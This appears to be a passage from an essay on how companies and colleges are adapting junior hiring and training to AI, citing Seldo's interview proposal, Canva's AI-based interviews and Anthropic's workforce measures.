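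Other companies are changing how they choose beginners. In *A proposal*, Seldo (2026) argues that hiring juniors has become riskier because nobody knows how to test for a job that no longer consists of programming. He proposes that candidates question an AI playing a customer, then use a second AI to build what the customer needs. The design company Canva replaced its interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI. Better interviews could help companies avoid trainees who turn out badly, but the juniors they hire would still need training.

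Colleges are experimenting with internships tailored to particular businesses, which could move some of the cost of training away from employers. Anthropic has set up an early-warning system and moves staff between jobs internally. But 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese article on the study, reports that Anthropic considers steps by individual companies insufficient to fix the shortage of entry-level jobs. Anthropic also suggests that technology employers give workers shares, so they benefit from AI's success. Shares that employees receive only after several years would give trained engineers a reason to stay, which the company in the example needs most.

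No one seems to have published results on whether any of these measures produces better supervisors, though companies could find out by testing whether their trainees catch planted errors.
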